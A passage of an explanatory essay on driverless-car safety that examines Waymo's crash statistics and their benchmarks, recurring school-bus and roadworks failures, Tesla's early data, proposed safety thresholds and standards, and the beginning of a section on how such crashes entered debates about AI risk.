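The companies' best defence is that critics are wrong to think the staff are secretly driving the cars. Waymo's figures support this, since 70 people could not drive some 1,200 moving cars, and a typical exchange lasts only seconds. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend, and Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, compares it to air traffic control.

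Koopman rejects the first comparison because he doesn't think robotaxis are viable for general use without the help. The second comparison is better, but it doesn't make the job less critical, since air traffic controllers' mistakes can kill people even though they don't fly the aircraft. The agent in Michigan couldn't steer or brake the Waymo, but a one-word answer was enough to send it past a school bus.

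A stronger form of the defence is that passengers and pedestrians need the software and staff together to be safe, whichever of the two handled a given junction. Waymo's crash record already includes the effects of its agents' good and bad advice. If that record is much better than the human benchmark, an error like the one in Austin is a reason to improve the system rather than abandon it.

This is the right standard for everyday driving, but it has gaps. A record from one ratio of staff to cars may not hold if the company expands its fleet faster than its staff, or if the software requests help less often. The record also contains very few days like 20 December. Crash statistics would also omit the ambulance that spent 40 minutes behind a stopped robotaxi, because there was no collision.

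## How safe are driverless cars now, and what still goes wrong?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. The evidence for this is strong, but it is not yet clear whether they also cause fewer deaths. The cars have also illegally passed more than two dozen stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo announced a fix. Most of the evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo's record because the company, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest US fleet and publishes the most data.

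### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly updates the crash statistics it posts online. The version online in late November 2026 covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The figures count every crash in a category, whoever was at fault.

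| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, the researchers weight each one by its share of Waymo's miles.

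The human rate for crashes with any injury is also adjusted upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of these crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent lower. The human rates in the other two categories are not adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

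The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A Waymo that crashes after 100 miles has done as badly as either of them, so its crash rate should be compared with the human rate per vehicle. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

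Crash rates also matter more than totals while the fleet is growing. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling.

### Three serious crashes against an expected 58

If 55 fewer serious crashes are a 95 percent reduction, the benchmark predicts about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. The rates for each city imply that two of Waymo's crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

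A count of three is so small that chance could easily have made it one or six. By the usual formula for rare events, it is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. Compared with the expected 58, that means a true reduction of between about 85 and 99 percent. The 95 percent figure is therefore uncertain, but chance alone can't explain a gap this large.

A mistake in the benchmark would be more worrying, because driving more miles would not correct it. San Francisco's benchmark is the obvious one to check, since the city accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected crashes but less than a third of the miles. Excluding San Francisco, Waymo had one serious crash, compared with about 25 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 96 percent. Even if the whole benchmark were twice the true human rate, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

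The previous edition, which Waymo (2026) summarised in June, covered 220 million miles and reported 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94 percent reduction. Those figures also imply three serious crashes, so the next 50 million miles apparently added none. However, some recent serious crashes may be missing, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the severity as unknown until it gets one.

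### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total of 271 million miles was close to that distance, and at more than four million miles a week, the fleet must have passed it in July. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026. Metzger reports no finding that Waymo was to blame for any of them.

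In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle then hit them. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, when an SUV hit a man and threw him into a Waymo, according to the police account in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026).

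The first two should count in Waymo's statistics, which include any crash in which something hit the Waymo, regardless of fault. They are probably two of the three serious crashes. The Dallas death does not count because it happened after June and outside the five areas.

Kalra and Paddock's test also counts deaths regardless of fault. A fleet with two deaths needs about 580 million miles to pass it, and a fleet with three needs about 710 million. At the death rate they used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so two deaths are no evidence of a difference either way. Waymo's death rate is likely lower than that of human drivers, because its rate of serious crashes is far lower and because its software can't drive drunk and is designed to obey speed limits, which removes or reduces two causes of deaths in human driving. But there are still too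 few deaths to confirm this directly.

### Can outsiders trust the figures?

Waymo's own researchers developed the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published an earlier version in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers check whether a method is sound, but don't usually investigate the crashes themselves.

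Outsiders can do some of that work, because Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes a list of the ones it counts, along with its mileage. The newsletter Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed all 78 driverless Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 someone hit a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. Waymo wrote the crash reports, so the review isn't fully independent, but a company would struggle to disguise dozens of rear-end collisions.

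The same pattern appears in Waymo's figures for injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, where safety depends heavily on the driver behind.

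Insurance claims are another way to check safety, and they differ from crash counts because they depend partly on who was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of claims. The first, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than among human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo employees also co-wrote these studies, but the human claims came from an insurer's records instead of police reports, so mistakes in police data can't explain the result.

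Critics also point out that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to hurt. This must account for some of the difference, but it can't explain why Waymo injures 93 percent fewer pedestrians, or why airbags deploy less often, since they go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

A better objection is that the benchmark averages all human drivers, including drunk, tired and reckless ones, many of them in old cars. Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes little difference. When the second Swiss Re study compared Waymo only with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction in injury claims fell from 92 to 90 percent. But nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel, so there is no comparable crash rate to show how Waymo compares with them. The statistics do show that Waymo is safer on average than the drivers now on the road, which is the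 relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis.

The benchmark also leaves out crashes that robotaxis cause between other vehicles, which they may do more often than human drivers. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't equipped for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. The second rule makes sense, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too, and it affects only 2 of the 78 cases that the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed. But the newsletter found that Waymo's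 own mistakes usually involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long, and those are the mistakes most likely to cause a crash between other vehicles.

Finally, the figures apply only to the places where the cars have driven. Waymo now serves 15 metropolitan areas, but the statistics cover five, none of which gets much snow.

### Tesla and the other operators

Tesla's record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By mid-October it had published its first safety report, which listed 3.11 million driverless miles since January, with no injuries or airbag deployments. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four crashes that set off airbags over that distance (*5 млн км без единой аварии, в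 7 раз безопаснее человека*, 2026).

If four is the right number of airbag crashes to expect from human drivers, a fleet only as safe as they are would have about a 1 in 55 chance of having none. The absence of such crashes is therefore fair evidence that Tesla's cars have fewer moderate crashes than human drivers on the streets they use. It is almost no evidence about serious crashes. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average about 0.5 serious crashes in 3.11 million miles, so most fleets as safe as human drivers would also have none.

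Tesla's total leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor aboard, but federal data include crashes on those trips. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its staff wrote with the help of AI, counts 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Four involved the Cybercab, a model built without a steering wheel or pedals for Tesla's driverless service. Tesla also tests versions with steering wheels and human drivers, so another four Cybercab crashes, two of which caused injuries, appear in the separate federal file for driver assistance.

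Tesla redacts most of the details in its crash reports, so outsiders cannot sort its crashes by cause as Understanding AI did with Waymo's. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence is three videos and four incidents, none of them crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

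Amazon's Zoox, in Las Vegas, and May Mobility, in several small cities, run much smaller services than Waymo and generally disclose less. Each company uses its own software, so Waymo's safety record is not evidence that Zoox's or May Mobility's cars are safe.

### The school buses

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By 11 November, Atlanta's public schools had reported six such cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

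Austin's school district documented more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, with 19 between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one in which the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. None of the cases caused an injury.

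The cars usually detected the bus and slowed or stopped, but then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo explained in its recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), that it had designed its software not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software could therefore treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drive it on to clear the path.

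Making way for buses is sensible in ordinary traffic, but here it overrode the reason for stopping. The perception system had not missed anything, so this failure is more like the one involving Uber's emergency rules than a network's mistake about an unfamiliar object. The explanation may also be incomplete, because the recall covers software released from 20 August 2025, but the Atlanta district dates its cases from May.

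Waymo finished installing an update on 17 November. Its chief safety officer said the change had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but his statement, as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), gave no figures. The Austin district had recorded at least five more violations after an earlier assurance that the problem was solved. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was fixed. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

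The district had recorded 20 violations by 1 December, and it released its videos. That month Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the recall took no cars off the road because it formally covered an update Waymo had already installed. Wired reported in March 2026 that the district had also tried to help Waymo solve the problem, but had failed. In January a remote assistant's wrong answer had sent another Waymo past a bus in Austin, which shows that fixing the priority rule would not prevent every violation.

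In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete. The two districts had recorded about two dozen incidents before that date, so if NHTSA's count includes all of them, at least as many came after it.

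Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, and it doesn't contradict NHTSA, since the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. But the lack of citations doesn't prove that the fault is gone, because a car receives one only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

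Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta incident an "edge case" in 2025. The term fits poorly, because school buses stop many times every school day and the same violation happened repeatedly within weeks. In Koopman's comparison of two imaginary systems, engineers should be able to find and remove failures of the same kind that keep recurring. Here they found the failure quickly, but a year later the regulator still doubted that they had removed it.

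### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. A crossing guard and other children were nearby, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026).

The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo says a human driver could not have slowed as quickly, which is plausible, since the software reacts fast and doesn't get distracted. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting.

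If the Waymo had been travelling at the school zone's limit of 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped short of the child. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance a car needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from just under 16 mph. Many human drivers would have been going faster and hit the child harder, but a careful driver who saw a school, a crossing guard and a double-parked SUV might have slowed down before there was any child to detect.

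### Floods and roadworks

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in 2026 because its software sometimes drove them into standing water. In one case, an empty car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. The company also paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May.

Failures at freeway roadworks have proved harder to fix. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, and its filing described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic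 on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. As with the school buses, the same kind of failure recurred after Waymo had identified the problem and issued a recall.

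### How both can be true

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still have a persistent fault, because the rate mostly reflects common situations. Nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were collisions between vehicles at intersections. A company can greatly improve its record by handling ordinary intersections well, even if its cars behave badly around something that accounts for very few of human drivers' crashes.

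The school-bus violations have no effect on Waymo's crash statistics because none of them caused a crash. Even if some had, the effect would be small. In autumn 2025, the fleet drove about two million miles a week and made roughly one known illegal pass per million miles. Suppose the fault had continued at that rate and one pass in 100 had seriously injured a child, a figure invented for this example. Waymo's serious crash rate would rise from its current level of about 1.1 per 100 million miles to 2.1, compared with a human benchmark of about 21. Waymo would still have 90 percent fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, but at more than four million miles a week, its cars would seriously injure about two children a year in this way.

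The overall rate therefore can't show whether a particular fault is dangerous or whether a fix has worked. For school buses, we would need to know how often cars that encounter a stopped bus illegally pass it, before and after each update, and how often human drivers do so on the same streets. Waymo's published comparison offers no evidence about freeway roadworks because it excludes freeways.

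## How safe must a driverless car be before it is deployed?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but Austin's school district asked the company to keep them off the road during school-bus hours. Waymo declined. The company judged whether its cars were safe enough by their low average crash rate, while the district judged by a fault that kept recurring.

A reliability threshold is the failure rate below which people judge a system fit to deploy for a given use. To set one, people must choose how to measure exposure (in miles or hours, for example), whose driving to use as the baseline, which harms to count, and who decides whether the car has passed. Much of the disagreement about driverless cars comes from people making these choices differently.

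### Slightly better than the average driver

The best-known argument for a low threshold is RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by David Groves and Nidhi Kalra. It compares allowing automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

The results come from a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions and others, such as the growth in traffic and the future safety of ordinary cars. The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

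| | Deploy early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The number of lives automated cars save in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, times the cars' share of miles driven, times their safety advantage. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. If automated cars drive 5 percent of miles and are 10 percent safer, they save about 185 lives a year. At 80 percent of miles and 90 percent safer, they save about 26,600. Almost all the benefit therefore comes late, when the cars are common and much safer, and an early launch helps mainly by bringing that period forward.

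By the same logic, launching cars that drive slightly worse than humans could be worthwhile if it made them improve and spread sooner. Few people would accept this, because the extra deaths would be among road users who never agreed to take part.

Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the scenarios. At best it saved about as many, and only if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Waymo's record makes that seem less implausible. Its fleet drives about 0.01 percent of US miles and already has about 95 percent fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. But Waymo needed more than 15 years to achieve this, on city streets it had chosen, and its effect on deaths is still unproven. Waiting may lead to fewer additional deaths than the report suggests, but that doesn't make it better than deploying earlier.

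The model also leaves out public reaction. Kalra said that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The backlash after the dragging in San Francisco ended Cruise's robotaxi business but has not halted the industry, and Waymo kept expanding. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the report.

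### Hundreds of times better

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposes a far stricter target. It argues that society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines. It puts the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and asks for a rate 1,000 times lower, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The figure comes partly from aviation, where the paper says it is the probability that a wing will come off in mid-air.

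Their human rate is too high for the United States. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and an assumed average of 30 mph, it is

(1.2 / 100,000,000) × 30 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

or one death every 2.8 million hours. The target is therefore about 360 times better than human drivers, not 1,000. It is still extremely demanding. If every car in the country met it, US roads would have about 100 deaths a year.

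There is only weak evidence that the public wants driverless cars to be a hundred times as safe as human drivers. Liu and colleagues found in a 2018 survey that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and passengers already pay to ride in driverless cars that nobody has shown to be that safe.

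Road testing could not confirm the target either, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles. They propose to prove part of the car's safety mathematically, using a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns duties such as keeping a safe distance into formulas. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

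where *v* is the speed of the car behind, *ρ* its response time, *a* the most it might accelerate before it responds, and *b* the braking it can count on. The car in front has speed *w* and brakes at up to *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while braking. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap is 22 metres.

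A car that obeys all the rules should never cause a crash if it perceives the road correctly. To cover perception errors, the researchers rely on separate sensing subsystems that fail independently, so each of two subsystems can fail as often as once in 32,000 hours. Confirming one subsystem's failure rate takes roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving rather than a billion.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), part of a project to validate RSS, found that the following-distance rule compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking. The rule also requires knowing how hard each car can brake, which depends on tyres, slope and road surface. If the car always allowed for ice by setting *b* to 1 m/s², while the car in front could still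 brake at 8 m/s², the 22-metre gap would become 206 metres, and few people would want to ride in a car that kept so far back.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into many narrow sets of conditions, each with its own proof. The car then has to recognise which set it is in, and it could choose the wrong one if a damp road looks dry. The method is valuable because it can rule out some bad decisions by the planning software. But the claim of 10⁻⁹ still depends on perception working and on sensors failing independently, and these assumptions are the ones that fail in rare conditions.

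### What an average can hide

Both of these thresholds reduce safety to one number. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that driverless cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this isn't enough. They give two deliberately extreme examples:

- Total deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.
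- Pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining one happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

These examples raise different objections. In the first, the cars save many lives but make one vulnerable group much worse off. In the second, pedestrians as a group are far safer, but the objection is that the remaining deaths come from negligence, a lack of the care an ordinarily prudent person would take. A human driver who killed someone this way could not escape blame by pointing to years of safe driving.

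Comparing a driverless car with the average car can also credit the software with safety that comes from the car itself. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over some distance. New cars with automatic emergency braking have 70 over the same distance when people drive them and 90 when the software does. The company can truthfully claim 10 percent fewer crashes than average, although its software has 29 percent more crashes than people driving the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

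One reply is that banning a car that prevents most deaths would kill people for the sake of a principle. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that Waymo's school-bus violations should be judged by how often they occur, how they compare with human driving and how quickly the company fixes them. This reply is convincing for the stop signs, where a ban would leave pedestrians in more danger, but weaker for the school buses, because the children who bear the extra risk are not the people who benefit most.

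A ban is also rarely the only option. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) lists several principles that safety engineers use. One, known by its French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. Another, ALARP, requires the company to reduce each identified risk until the cost of going further becomes extreme. A car that is much safer than human drivers but rolls through stop signs meets the first requirement but not the second.

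Combining the two gives a better rule than either alone. The average can be used to decide whether a car belongs on the road at all, and known faults can be used to limit where and when it drives. The Austin district's request fits this rule. Waymo would have lost some rides, but the safety benefit would have remained for the rest of the day.

Koopman told the same 2023 audience that "Safe Enough is not a single number", but according to notes of the discussion, he also wanted cars to be 100 times better than human drivers. This included a factor of 10 for uncertainty about their performance and another factor of 10 for shifted risks and unknown failures. Even Waymo, with about a twentieth of the human rate of serious crashes, would not meet that standard. A margin for uncertainty makes sense before launch, but it should shrink as evidence accumulates.

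### Standards without a number

Engineering standards mostly avoid fixing a failure rate and instead tell companies how to look for hazards and justify their conclusions.

An older car-industry standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. But the Tesla in the Williston crash could drive under a truck without any malfunction, because its designers had not built it to recognise crossing traffic. ISO 21448, which engineers call SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards like this, where the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

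The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether they are safe or unsafe and whether engineers know about them. For a known unsafe scenario, the company can improve the software or narrow the ODD, for example by keeping the car off flooded roads. It then searches for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, so that engineers can work on them too.

Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown. Koopman and colleagues describe the standard's aim as discovering as many of them as possible with a given level of effort. When there are many different hazards and each is rare, a company can meet the standard and still leave most of them undiscovered. The company also sets its own criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable, so compliance shows that it has looked carefully, but not that its car has reached a particular level of safety.

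The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its lead author, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes for the company to address, and requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

For example, a company might claim that its car will not pass a stopped school bus. It could argue that the car detects the bus, recognises its signals, stops, and stays stopped until the signals end. Each step needs evidence, such as test results or records of real encounters. For the last step, the company must also check every rule that could set a stopped car moving again. A thorough check might have caught Waymo's rule about clearing the way for priority vehicles and the risk of a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

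A safety case also has to remain true after launch. If a car illegally passes a stopped school bus, the company has to find out which part of the argument was wrong. The method suits rare failures better than a pass mark based on test miles, because one incident can expose a false assumption long before that assumption affects the crash rate. However, the company writes its own case and has a reason to believe it. An assessor can find gaps in the argument but may miss the same hazards the company missed.

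### What the law requires

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No federal human benchmark | Accident data and careful human driving | Careful and competent human drivers |
| Exposure | No national duty to report driverless miles | Hours of operation, in an indicative target | No numerical measure |
| Harms | Unreasonable risk of crashes, injury or death | Deaths, in the indicative target | Unsafe behaviour and added risk to any group |
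| Who decides before launch | The company, plus states that require permits | Vehicle approval authorities | The Secretary of State for Transport |

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Fraade-Blanar points out in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that these standards cover areas such as brakes and crash protection but traditionally do not address automated driving systems. A company whose design does not meet a standard can apply for an exemption. One type of exemption, which RAND described in 2017, allowed 2,500 vehicles a year if they provided at least as much protection as the standard.

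The main federal safety test comes after deployment. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if the car's average record is excellent. It can therefore pursue Waymo over how its cars behave around school buses, even though no child has been hurt. Outsiders often can't calculate an average record. IIHS, an insurance-funded safety institute, found that most companies published few or no figures for driverless miles and that no national rule required them to.

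EU law comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its system is free of unreasonable risk, using criteria the manufacturer sets. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. That is a little under a third of the US human rate calculated above, but 100 times Mobileye's target. To demonstrate this rate by driving alone, a manufacturer would still need to cover about 900 million miles at 30 mph without a death, more than three times the distance in Waymo's published record.

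Great Britain has written a demanding test but has not yet brought it into force. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to set principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the government published a draft in June 2026 and still had to analyse the responses in October. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) reports that robotaxis began carrying passengers in London that September, but with safety drivers.

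The British baseline excludes drivers who are impaired, distracted or breaking traffic rules, which makes it stricter than a baseline of all drivers. In a 2023 talk, Koopman attributed 28 percent of fatal US crashes to alcohol-impaired driving. If we assume that drunk drivers cover 3 percent of miles, the death rate for everyone else is about 26 percent below the average. A car only 10 percent better than average, which Kalra and Groves would allow, would be less safe than those other drivers.

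But nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash. The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), rejects a numerical target partly because the benchmark is difficult to set and early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Its draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with emergency services. The department reasons that cars will be as safe as careful drivers if they behave like them.

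Passing a driving test is weaker evidence of safety for software than for people. An examiner can judge a person in under an hour because people who handle ordinary traffic well usually also understand that someone may be trapped under the car. Software can pass the same test without that understanding. The British plan partly allows for this by adding evidence from simulation and track tests before approval, and yearly monitoring of the fleet afterwards.

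The department quotes a draft of new UN rules that would similarly require driverless cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety would have to support this. The department expected the rules to take effect in early 2027.

Koopman thinks the most important ethical issue in deployment is who decides that a car is ready, and on what evidence. When the decision is mainly the company's, as it was with Uber in Tempe, the company judges its own car while standing to gain from an early launch. NHTSA proposed rules in 2020 that would have required a safety case, but by 2023 the proposal had stalled. Independent approval is better, but requiring proof of safety first can delay the driving that would provide it. The British consultation, for example, cites Waymo's crash record to support its view that driverless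 cars can outperform the average driver. That record exists because American regulators let the cars drive millions of miles before anyone could prove how safe they were.

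## How did the crashes enter the argument about AI risk?

In the mid-2010s, several prominent researchers saw AI's limitations as a reason not to fear it. By 2021, others were describing the same limitations as dangerous in themselves, often citing self-driving cars. The Tempe crash had a smaller documented role in this change than its fame suggests.

### Too limited to be dangerous

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his book *Superintelligence* that machines far more intelligent than people might pursue harmful goals. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, replied that November in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He argued that deep learning could pick out images of cats without knowing what a cat is, and that it gave a machine no goals. He thought a malevolent AI would need goals, a direct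 understanding of the world and a deep understanding of people, and he expected these to take centuries to develop.

Brooks's example was iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and has triply redundant protection against falling down stairs, but it doesn't distinguish a person from any other obstacle. Brooks thought this showed how far robots were from plotting against anyone. The Robot Report quotes him calling AI systems "very narrow tools".

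In a December 2014 essay, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, excerpts the essay. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described existing systems as "narrow savants that can do one thing super well."

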